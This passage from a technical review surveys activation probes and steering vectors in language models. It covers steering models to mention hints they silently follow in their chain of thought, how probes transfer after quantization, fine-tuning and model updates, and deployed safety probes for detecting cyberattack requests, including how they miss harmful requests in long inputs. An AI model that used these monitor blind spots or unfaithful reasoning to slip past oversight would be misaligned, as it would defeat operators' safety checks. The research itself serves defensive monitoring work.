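The gates removed most or all of the damage from fixed steering, but none of the gated versions differed significantly from no steering. With 300 questions, only a large effect would have been significant. For the version with scaled strength, the 95% interval calculated from the counts of changed answers is about −3 to +9 points, which is consistent with both a useful gain and no gain.

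The gate was also barely selective, flagging 93% of tokens at a limit of 0.5 and 61% even at 0.3. Liu had fitted the probe on the last token of finished replies but applied it to tokens in the middle of the reasoning, where its estimates were mostly too low. The result is therefore better evidence against applying a probe to new token positions than against gating itself.

Across individual questions, the correlation between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering was −0.002. A rule that steers an item harder when the probe indicates a higher risk of a problem would therefore have had no useful signal here. MERA also rarely helped with exam questions.

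A fitted nonlinear edit did somewhat better. Liu trained a small neural network to move the hidden states of overthinking replies towards the average for correct replies, and accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.7%. A paired test gives p = 0.025, but the gain is smaller than the gap in accuracy between the best and worst unsteered runs, so the experiment needs repeating.

### Making models mention a hint

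If good detection meant good steering, the settings with the best probes should also respond most to steering. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) compared probe quality with the response to steering across several kinds of hint. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. Models often follow such a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning (their chain of thought). The researchers steered the models to mention the hint more often.

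The experiments covered Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B, with 129 to 165 test questions per setting. Only the largest model, Gemma-3 12B, responded reliably to steering. On MMLU questions, steering raised the share of its replies that mentioned the hint from 62% to 89%. Among replies that followed the hint, the share that didn't mention it fell from 31% to 5%. The model was about as likely to choose the hinted option as before, so steering seems to have changed how often it mentioned the hint more than how much it relied on it.

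The researchers tried four hints on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found no relation in any model between a probe's AUROC and the effect of steering. In Gemma-3 12B, the probe for an unethically obtained insider tip had an AUROC of 0.64, and steering raised mentions of the tip by 18 points. The probe for a hint about how to fool the grader had an AUROC of 0.66, and steering raised mentions by 1 point.

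This is weak evidence that no relation exists. There are only four hints per model, so a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, and all the AUROCs lie between 0.61 and 0.70. The probes also fitted their training data perfectly, a sign of overfitting, and the researchers picked each layer by its score on the test set. Across the three question sets, the order of steering effects matched the order of the probes' AUROCs in Gemma-3 12B, but not in the other models. Braun and colleagues found, over many more datasets, that better-separated activations correlate with better steering. Separation is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist behaviours, but steering still has to be tested on each one.

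The source of the vector mattered less than the questions it was applied to. Vectors fitted on one hint worked about as well on the others, and four ways of fitting them gave similar results. If steering does not work in a setting, refitting the vector on better examples may help little.

### Flipping a wrong minus sign

A multi-step answer can also fail at a single token, which makes it easier to see where steering works. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) collected solutions in which a model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign but did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. They tested five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on determinants and integration by parts.

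To locate the decision, they applied each model's output matrix to its intermediate layers and recorded how strongly each layer favoured the sign the model later wrote. In every model, this preference usually peaked in the last quarter of the layers. They then replayed each solution up to the wrong sign and subtracted a direction representing "minus" from the hidden state.

Steering one direction flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in integration by parts in Llama-3.3-70B. In Qwen, Gemma and Mistral-Small, it flipped between 24% and 70% of wrong signs, depending on the model and task. It flipped almost none in Phi-4, although Phi-4's decisions on determinants were the most concentrated in late layers, with 97% of errors peaking there. About 15 of Phi-4's layers each contributed to the sign, and the wrong sign led by a median of 17.8 logits, which was too much for steering one direction to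 overcome.

These directions affect which sign the model writes, independently of whether that sign is correct. The same push also turned correct minus signs into errors, while in Llama it left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged. Using it to improve a model's mathematics would require a way to detect when a minus sign is wrong, which the experiment does not provide. The researchers also measured only the sign token in replayed text, so the results don't show how often the final answer would be correct.

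### One vector with four behaviours

The experiments so far assume that a direction has one meaning and that the strength sets how much of it to add. Both assumptions are part of the linear representation hypothesis. Hewitt quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, who described two parts of the hypothesis in 2024. "Composition as addition" means that a model represents several features by the sum of their vectors. "Intensity as scaling" means that a longer vector represents more of the feature, or more confidence that it is present.

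One of Hewitt's trained vectors produces four behaviours, each alone at a different strength, which contradicts the idea that scaling a vector only changes the intensity of one behaviour. Two others sum to a vector that steers towards an unrelated task, so adding vectors doesn't always combine their effects. Hewitt trained these vectors by gradient descent to make the steered model assign a high probability to the desired replies, with a KL penalty on other changes.

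A toy layer shows how a network can respond in this way. Let r(x) = max(0, x), a common building block that outputs zero until its input becomes positive. Suppose behaviours A and B depend on the strength a as follows:

A = r(a) − 2r(a − 1) + r(a − 2)

B = r(a − 2) − 2r(a − 3) + r(a − 4)

| Strength a | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who wants B would choose a strength of 3. If a probe's score then halved the strength for another item, that item would get 1.5, which produces some of A and none of B. For such a vector, changing the strength changes which behaviour appears rather than how intense it is, so no rule that scales strength in proportion to a score can work across the whole range.

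One objection is that gradient descent can find vectors that a model never uses by itself, because a vector with thousands of adjustable numbers can satisfy four conditions in many ways. On this view, a mean difference or a sparse autoencoder feature is more natural because it comes from the model's activity on real text.

Hewitt rejects the distinction because optimised vectors often steer better than mean differences and damage the text less, and because an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also odd. Hewitt asks anyone who relies on naturalness to define it precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, but accepts that such a definition may exist.

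Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* gives some reason to doubt that common steering vectors correspond neatly to a model's concepts. If a concept's steering vector were that concept's own direction, a sparse autoencoder should break it down into features that include the feature for that concept. Across 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, the matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. The test depends on the autoencoder having a correctly labelled feature for each concept, so some of the failures may be due to the autoencoder.

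Hewitt's reply refutes the claim that every direction has one fixed meaning. For mean-difference vectors, however, treating intensity as scaling can still be a fair approximation within a limited range, such as the straight part of the curves that Xu and colleagues measured. Finding where that range ends requires testing the model's behaviour at several strengths.

### What a probe can do without steering

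Although the medical probe failed to correct answers, it could still rank them by how likely they were to be correct. Liu used a probe on the finished reply to estimate whether its answer was correct. The probe had a modest AUROC of 0.610 on the 1,273 test questions, while the best of five simple measures, which included the probability of the most likely token, had 0.569. If the system kept only the 60% of answers with the highest probe scores and passed the rest to a person, accuracy on the kept answers would be 72.3%, 5.5 points higher than on the full set.

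The model's stated confidence ranked the answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.635. But changing the prompt to ask for it lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, whereas a probe doesn't change the reply.

Liu also used the probe to choose between answers, keeping the highest-scoring of ten replies the model wrote to each question. This raised accuracy by 5.3 points, far more than any fixed steering vector in the study did. A majority vote over the same number of replies raised it by 7.4 points without a probe. With only three replies, the probe's choice was right for 70.6% of questions and the majority vote for 69.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both methods require generating extra replies, while steering adds almost no computation to generating one.

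## Tests of probes and vectors after the model or its serving changes

A probe can rank answers or set a steering strength only while the model produces hidden states like those in the probe's training data. Operators often compress a model, fine-tune it, change how they serve it or replace it with a newer release. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test how well a probe or vector fitted before one of these changes works afterward.

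### Rounding noise from batch size and number format

The server's batch size and the number of bits it uses to store each number slightly alter the hidden states. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. A different batch size can change the order in which a graphics processor adds. For example, with three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

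In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how much this affects probes in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Khatri fitted 768 probes for spam and for the sentiment of film reviews at a batch size of 4, then ran them at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and in the number formats float32 (32 bits), float16 and bfloat16 (both 16 bits). The models always chose the most likely next token, so differences between runs came from rounding, not random sampling.

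The table shows how often the same probe gave a different verdict on the same example in two runs. The middle columns split the examples by whether the two runs generated the same tokens at every position checked.

| Token the probe reads | All examples | Same text | Diverged text | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.076% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
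| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

When both runs produced the same text, the rate of changed verdicts hardly grew over the reply. Examples whose text diverged made up about a fifth of the total but about 96% of the changed verdicts at the 20th token. Their verdicts weren't especially easy to change to begin with, since only 0.11% of them changed at the prompt, where both runs read the same words.

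The text diverges because the model picks each token from more than 100,000 candidates, and the top two are often almost tied, so a tiny rounding difference can swap their order. In bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the first generated token in 2.1% of examples but only 0.14% of the probes' verdicts at the prompt. By the 20th token, the two runs had different tokens in a quarter of examples, so in those examples the probe was applied to a different reply. In float32, changing the batch size changed none of the generated tokens and none of the 201,960 verdicts.

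Overall accuracy doesn't reflect most of these changes because they cancel out. If 28 of 1,000 verdicts change, with 15 going from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 0.2 points. The changes Khatri found were almost balanced, and accuracy understated their number by a factor of two to nine. AUROC moved by at most 0.0005. An operator can ignore the changes if only the average needs to be stable, but not if they have to explain why the system blocked a request today that it passed yesterday.

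Spam and sentiment are easy to detect, and production servers use much larger batches, so a safety probe with more borderline cases could be less stable. For probes that read generated text, Khatri suggests software that rounds the same way at every batch size, or running the finished text through the model again under fixed settings. Khatri did not test steering, but a gate that reads generated tokens, like the one in DSAS, would presumably give different strengths once the text diverged.

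### Compressing the weights

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16, so the model needs less memory. INT8 and NF4 are common 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Quantization permanently alters the weights, unlike a change of batch size.

Linear probes mostly keep working after a model is quantized. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes conversations, personal data, and requests that a model should refuse. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 combinations of quantized model, probe, layer and random seed, and it never fell below 0.70.

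Quantizing a model may also change the steering strength it needs and how much damage steering does. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, studied both in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They steered three models towards positive or negative sentiment and four towards longer or shorter reasoning, refitting the mean-difference vector at each precision. At equal strength, one version could show less damage only because steering had less effect on it. They therefore compared damage at the strengths that produced the same change in sentiment in each version, usually half the full-precision model's largest effect.

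The quantized models needed between 0.74 and 1.12 times the full-precision strength, some needing less and others more. Keeping the old strength would therefore make steering up to 35% too strong or up to 11% too weak. That error is modest for most purposes but large enough to justify a new sweep.

Bhandari and Wade measured how much steering lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At full precision, accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points. INT8 changed this loss by −1.0 points (90% interval −2.6 to +0.7), so any extra loss is small. The NF4 estimate was −1.7 points, but its interval is wider (−6.7 to +3.3), so a noticeable extra loss is possible.

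Quantizing Mistral-7B to NF4 lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering, a larger drop than steering caused. Steering then appeared to reduce accuracy less in the quantized model than in the full-precision one, partly because the quantized model had fewer correct answers to lose. Comparisons of steering's effect across precisions should therefore include the unsteered accuracy of each version.

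Steering the length of the reasoning had a sharper limit. Steering towards shorter reasoning reduced its length by at most 12% to 30%, depending on the model. Slightly stronger steering made the models stop immediately and return nothing. Llama worked reliably only at strengths from −6 to 8, and Mistral only from −4 to 4. Quantized versions failed at roughly the same strengths as the originals. Near these limits, the share of failed replies is a better guide than the average length, which can look normal until the model fails.

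### Reusing an old steering vector on a compressed model

Bhandari and Wade refitted vectors on quantized models, and the results were very similar to the full-precision vectors, with cosines of 0.989 to 0.998 for INT8 and 0.945 to 0.990 for NF4. Even at 0.945, about 95% of an old vector's length would lie along the new direction. This suggests that refitting is unnecessary, but they did not apply the old vectors to the quantized models.

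In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B away from toxic text. Makarov fitted each intervention at full precision, applied it unchanged to the NF4-quantized model, and compared it with a version refitted on that model. The interventions were the mean difference and three clustered maps, which group the fitting examples into clusters and push each token along a weighted mix of the clusters' vectors.

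Reusing the old mean difference or either of two clustered maps, instead of refitting them, made no significant difference to toxicity at any of three strengths. The 95% intervals include increases from reuse of up to 14% of the toxicity that remains after mean-difference steering. With the third map, the refitted version did significantly worse than the old one in four of six comparisons. That map is unstable even at full precision, where restarting the clustering was enough to change its average push by 12% to 29%. Refitting introduces new randomness, so it isn't automatically safer than reuse.

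The experiment covers one behaviour in two small models, with replies of at most 50 tokens. NF4 also raised the toxicity of the unsteered Granite model by 12%. The steered model can therefore write more toxic text than it did before compression, even when the unchanged vector works as well as a new one.

### Fine-tuning

Duan found that fine-tuning damaged probes far more than quantization did. The tests used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of combinations after LoRA and in 54% after QLoRA. In about 14% of combinations, it ended below 0.70. Merging the LoRA weights into the model made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how the server applies it.

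The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all kinds of update, large drops occurred in 57% of cases for probes of personal data, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes conversations and 8% for requests the model should refuse. Some of the fine-tuning deliberately changed how the models handled personal data, which may partly explain why large drops were most common for those probes. But the refusal probes stayed comparatively stable after fine-tuning on refusals, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always make its probe less accurate.

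Most of the information was still there after fine-tuning, since refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 combinations where Duan tried this. Duan also found a repair that uses a linear map, fitted on unlabelled prompts, to convert the updated model's hidden states into the old model's coordinates before applying the old probe. This resembles Sadeghi and Becker's transfer of probes between models.

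In a test of 216 combinations, this repaired all 111 that were damaged. The standard was low, since a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of the loss or reached an AUROC of 0.70. Repaired probes for personal data did much better than that, scoring 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Researchers have also used fitted maps to transfer steering vectors between models of different sizes, but *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports weak results for vectors that make a model follow instructions.

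Refitting doesn't always recover so much. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe while a model was trained with reinforcement learning to write better code. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and a probe refitted on the final model reached 0.792, recovering about half of the loss.

### Replacing a base model with its successors

Developers usually release a base model, which only predicts text, and then train successors from it. An instruction-tuned successor learns to answer requests. A distilled successor learns from text written by a stronger model, which in the following experiment was the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

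In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used XSTest to fit probes for unsafe requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to both kinds of successor. Each test used types of prompt left out of the probe's training data. The table gives the AUROC of the old probe and of a probe refitted on the successor.

| Base model | Old probe on base | Distilled: old / refitted | Rotation | Instruction-tuned: old / refitted | Rotation |
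|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 / 0.881 | 35° | 0.872 / 0.899 | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 / 0.930 | 35° | 0.925 / 0.948 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 / 0.923 | 31° | 0.926 / 0.951 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 / 0.958 | 31° | 0.938 / 0.948 | 17° |

Most old probes scored slightly higher on the successor than on the base model, and the largest loss was 0.011. Refitting would have raised their scores by between 0.006 and 0.033.

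"Rotation" in the title is the angle between the base model's mean difference and its successor's, both computed on the same safe and unsafe prompts. If the classes form round clouds and the successor only turns the line between their averages by an angle θ, the old probe's class separation d′ is multiplied by cos θ. At 30° that factor is 0.87, so a separation of 2 would fall to 1.73 and AUROC from 0.92 to 0.89. Even a rotation this large does little harm to the ranking.

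The old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation in the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. This may be because movement perpendicular to a probe's weights doesn't change its scores. Suppose the weights are (1, 0, 0) and the mean difference changes from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 0, 1). The mean difference has turned by 37°, but the average scores of the two classes are still 2 apart. This explanation is tentative because there are only four distilled models.

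Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated them about as much as it rotated the safety direction, so the rotation doesn't seem specific to safety. The angle poorly predicted the change in AUROC, which is a good reason to test an old probe directly.

These results look better than Duan's, even though distillation is a heavier change than LoRA. Much of the gap probably comes from what the probes detect. Duan's refusal probe, which also used XSTest, was the most stable of the four, with a median loss of 0.005. Duan also counted six fixed layers in each model, while Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best on the base model.

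A probe can transfer well to a successor model and still be weak. On a second dataset, OR-Bench, which contrasts toxic prompts with harmless ones that sound alarming, the probes scored only 0.67 to 0.84 on the base models, compared with 0.64 for a classifier given only the text. Their scores changed by −0.015 to +0.053 on the successors, a smaller effect than that of changing the prompts.

### Why the threshold needs resetting

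AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, so it can't show whether an old threshold still works. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested frozen guardrail probes on 16 public model updates. They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed. False alarms at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. In those 11 tests, AUROC changed by at most 0.0058.

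False alarms rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B replaced its base model. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the instruction-tuned model, false alarms fell to about a twentieth of their earlier rate, but the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. An operator who tracked only false alarms would have mistaken this for an improvement. The threshold's false-alarm rate changed by less than a tenth in two updates that added a stage of reinforcement learning, one each in the OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 families.

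A modest shift can produce such changes. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. Adding 1.3 to every score raises the share flagged to about 15%. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so AUROC does not change.

The remedy is to run the stored harmless prompts through the new model and move the threshold so that it again flags 1% of them. This needs no new labels, and it restored the false-alarm rate in all nine tests from the first phase of the study. Realigning the hidden states with a fitted map did not reliably restore the rate. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map, and the rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one kind and in 13 with the other.

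Shire and Kim did not steer, but MERA's formula shows how a shifted score would change per-item strength. In the earlier example with w = (0.1, 0.2) and t = 0.3, an item with a predicted error of 0.5 gets a push 4 times as long as w. If an update adds 0.1 to every score and the threshold stays at 0.3, many items get the wrong strength. The push for this item becomes 6 times as long as w, and an item originally predicted at 0.25, which MERA did not steer before the update, gets a push as long as w.

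### Steering vectors in successor models

There is less evidence on steering vectors than on probes, and it is less encouraging. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer, which made a model better at mathematics. They then inserted the vectors unchanged into related versions of the model. They scored how well the vectors transferred, where 1 means they helped as much as vectors trained on the receiving model and a negative score means they made it worse.

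| Model family | Base to instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned to base | Base to mathematics version | Mathematics version to instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.32 | −0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.28 | no such version | no such version |

When moved from a base model to its instruction-tuned version, as in a typical update, the vectors kept 55% to 94% of the gain. Across all 14 transfers, the median share kept was only about a third. Part of the loss may come from the strength used, since Sinii and colleagues inserted the vectors at their trained length. A new sweep of strengths might recover some of it.

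These vectors were trained on rewards, so an ordinary mean-difference vector may transfer better or worse. The probe results can't show which, because a direction that works well for detection may not work well for steering.

### Describing a hidden state by its similarity to anchors

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) found that a probe from one of two unrelated models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, performs at chance on the other. The probe still runs without an error message because the two models' hidden states have the same length.

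Relative representations avoid the mismatch in coordinates by describing each state through its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. Both models process the same anchor texts. For an input x and k anchors, the new description is

R(x) = [s(x, a₁), s(x, a₂), …, s(x, a_k)]

where s(x, a) = arccos(g(x)·g(a) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a)‖)) is the angle between the state for the input and the state for the anchor. Here g joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector, so nobody has to decide which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another.

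For example, suppose each state has two entries, and model A has anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a new state at (2, 1). The new state's angles to the anchors are 27° and 63°. Model B represents the same information with vectors rotated by 90° and doubled in length, so its anchors are at (0, 2) and (−2, 0) and its new state is at (−2, 4). The angles are still 27° and 63°. An ordinary probe with weights (1, 0) would return 2 in model A and −2 in model B, while a probe fitted on the angles would return the same score in both.

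Moving a probe to a new model takes one pass over the anchors, without labels. These experiments used 300 or 600 anchors. The comparison takes more computation than an ordinary probe. For Llama-3.1-8B with 300 anchors, it takes about 39 million multiplications per reading instead of 4,096, though the larger figure is still less than 1% of the computation needed to process one token.

### How far anchored probes carry

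Bakker and Louizos fitted linear probes on these descriptions and moved them between models from several families. The last column of the table gives the AUROC on a model not used for fitting. When several models had a labelled probe, the researchers used the one that transferred best among those models.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe from another model |
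|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU (two options) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA (two options) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails prompts | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a MATH-500 solution will be correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Averaged over each kind of task, the moved probes kept 85% to 99% of the above-chance AUROC of an anchored probe fitted on the target model. For mathematics, a moved anchored probe did as well as an ordinary probe fitted on the target with labels. Bakker and Louizos found larger losses in the share of positives caught at a 10% false-alarm rate, so a good average AUROC is not enough to approve a moved probe for use.

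Some probes failed when moved to another model. On TruthfulQA, every probe moved to Llama-3.2-3B performed close to chance, although a probe fitted on that model worked well. On mathematics, the probe moved to GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.52, compared with about 0.79 for one fitted on that model. The anchors' angles have not been shown to predict these failures, so checking a probe on a new model still requires some labelled examples.

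Changing the dataset as well as the model usually lowered scores more than changing the model alone. A probe fitted on MATH problems scored 0.705 on GSM8K problems in another model. That is modest, but higher than the 0.630 an ordinary probe scored on GSM8K in the same model it was fitted on. Probes for unsafe replies scored 0.796 when fitted on Toxic-chat and tested on BeaverTails, and 0.651 in the other direction. Toxic-chat contains real conversations, which lay further from the anchors than the curated BeaverTails prompts did.

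Bakker and Louizos also found that anchored probes held up better than ordinary ones when they fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models with LoRA and QLoRA. They did not test steering, and a list of angles cannot be added to a hidden state. The gradient of an anchored probe's score would give a steering direction, as Hedström and colleagues suggest for nonlinear probes, but it is unknown whether steering in that direction would change behaviour.

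### What to reuse, recalibrate or refit

Recalibrating here means choosing a new threshold or strength while keeping the old weights or vector. "Not tested" means none of these studies tried it.

| Change | Probe weights | Threshold | Steering vector and strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size or number format, probe reads the prompt | Reuse | Reuse | Not tested |
| Batch size or number format, probe reads generated text | Reuse, and count changed verdicts | Reuse | Not tested |
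| Quantization to INT8 or NF4 | Reuse, with a spot check | Not tested, so recheck it | Reuse the vector (tested under NF4, for toxicity, in two small models); recalibrate the strength |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA or QLoRA | Retest; realign or refit if AUROC has dropped | Recalibrate | Not tested |
| Further reinforcement learning | Refit, and expect only partial recovery | Held in two updates, but recheck it | Not tested |
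| Base model to instruction-tuned successor | Reuse for harmful requests; retest for other properties | Recalibrate | Refit; reward-trained vectors kept 55% to 94% of their gain, mean differences not tested |
| Base model to distilled successor | Reuse for harmful requests; retest for other properties | Recalibrate | Not tested |
| New release of an instruction-tuned model | Reuse for harmful requests | Recalibrate | Not tested |
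| Unrelated model | Refit, or use an anchored probe after a labelled check | Recalibrate | Refit; anchored versions not tested |
| Unrelated model and new dataset | Refit; an anchored probe is a stopgap | Recalibrate | Not tested |

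## Reports from probes used in deployed systems

In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published an account of fitting probes for widely used products. Both companies use the probes to detect requests for dangerous help, not to steer the model. The probes read hidden states that the model has already computed, so they add very little computation. Checking every request with a second, equally capable language model could double the cost of running the service.

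*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) fits probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes the user's input. This is difficult because such requests resemble ordinary security work, such as reviewing code for weaknesses, and because Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, while the fitting examples were short. The findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, but the published error rates come from test sets, not live use.

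### Averaging and taking the maximum on long inputs

Suppose a probe scores each token and the system flags an input if the pooled score is above zero. In this invented example, a harmful request consists of 20 consecutive tokens that score 5 each. Every other token scores −1, except one stray token that scores 6 in the long harmless input.

| Input | Average | Maximum | Highest average over 10 consecutive tokens |
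|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, 50 tokens | 1.4 | 5 | 5 |
| Harmful, 1,000,000 tokens | −1.0 | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless, 50 tokens | −1.0 | −1 | −1 |
| Harmless, 1,000,000 tokens | −1.0 | 6 | −0.3 |

Averaging works on the short input because the request makes up 40% of it. In the long input, the request makes up 0.002% and raises the average by only about 0.0001. No threshold could reliably detect that increase, since the averages of ordinary texts differ by far more.

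Taking the maximum finds the request at any length, but a long input is much more likely to contain a stray high score. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above zero, a 50-token input has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, while a million-token input is almost certain to cause one. Averaging over short windows and keeping the highest result avoids both problems in this example, because a single stray token can't raise a window's average above zero.

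An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, still dilutes a harmful request when the input is long enough. If each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the request carries over 99% of the weight in the short input but only 2% in the long one. The pooled score falls from about 5 to −0.9.

### New designs for long inputs

Kramár and colleagues pass each hidden state through a small neural network before scoring it. Most of their probes then use 10 heads, which are sets of scoring weights that fitting adjusts separately. They tried three ways of pooling the scores:

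- MultiMax takes the highest-scoring token for each head and adds up the results.
- The rolling-means probe computes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest.
- AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions, searched about 2,500 designs. The final one combines the highest and lowest values of several fitted features across the input.

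They compared these with older designs, including one from Anthropic that takes the maximum of a running average in which each new token counts for half.

The fitting set contained 3,175 examples, of which 1,928 were short harmful requests labelled by cybersecurity experts and 41 were harmful conversations with several turns. The validation set, used to choose thresholds, contained only short inputs. The test sets added long inputs, longer conversations and harmless security questions that sound suspicious.

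No prompt appears in more than one set. Harmless traffic for fitting came from one Google product, and harmless traffic for validation and testing came from another. The harmless validation prompts were unrelated to coding, while the harmless short test prompts were all about coding. A threshold therefore had to work on text unlike the text used to set it, as it would in deployment. The long test inputs were artificial, however. Most combined a short request with enough open-source code to reach nearly a million tokens, so the results may not carry over to a long chat or a large set of contracts.

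### What the Gemini tests found

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing a harmful request, and 2 for flagging a harmless security question that sounds suspicious. These weights reflect how rare real attacks are. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Detector | Ordinary short inputs flagged | Ordinary long inputs flagged | Harmful short inputs missed | Harmful long inputs missed | Weighted error |
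|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 6.2 |
| Linear, maximum of running average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 8.6 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 3.5 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| Rolling means | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.1 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Attention, also fitted on long inputs | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
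| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the detector | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 2.0 |

The linear probe with averaging missed nearly every harmful long input, and the attention probe missed 88%. (The paper describes the attention probe as flagging too much on long inputs, but its own figures show the opposite.) The running average caught almost all harmful long inputs but also flagged about one in seven ordinary ones. The rolling-means probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further work, kept both misses and false alarms to about 3% or less. But it missed 26% of harmful conversations with several turns, compared with 14% for Flash.

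The AlphaEvolve design's weights were fitted on short inputs, but the search that produced the design used error rates on some long inputs as feedback. The new designs are also less useful when input length doesn't change between fitting and testing. On 12 public datasets with similar texts for fitting and testing, an ordinary attention probe did just as well.

The paper also says that one variant of the rolling-means probe outperforms all the language models, but its weighted error was 2.50%, higher than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%). Small differences in this measure are hard to trust, because applying the stated weights to the published error rates gives 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the rolling-means probe, not the reported 2.0% and 2.6%. The large differences on long inputs don't depend on the weights.

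When harmful requests are rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 100 of a million short requests are harmful. At the rates in the table, the rolling-means probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so only about one flag in 78 would be correct. Refusing every flagged request would therefore mean refusing thousands of harmless ones.

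### Random seeds and the cost of fitting on long inputs

Fitting these probes starts from random weights, so each random seed gives a different probe. Kramár and colleagues fitted each design with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. Compared with the median seed, this reduced the weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, though for half of the designs the gain was about 0.3 points or less. For one design, the chosen seed did slightly worse than the median.

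The choice of design mattered more. At the median seed, the best design had a weighted error of about 2.7%, compared with 6.4% for the linear probe with averaging. The best seed on the test data was often much better than the one chosen using the validation set. This suggests that the validation set, which had no long inputs, poorly predicted which probe would work well on them.

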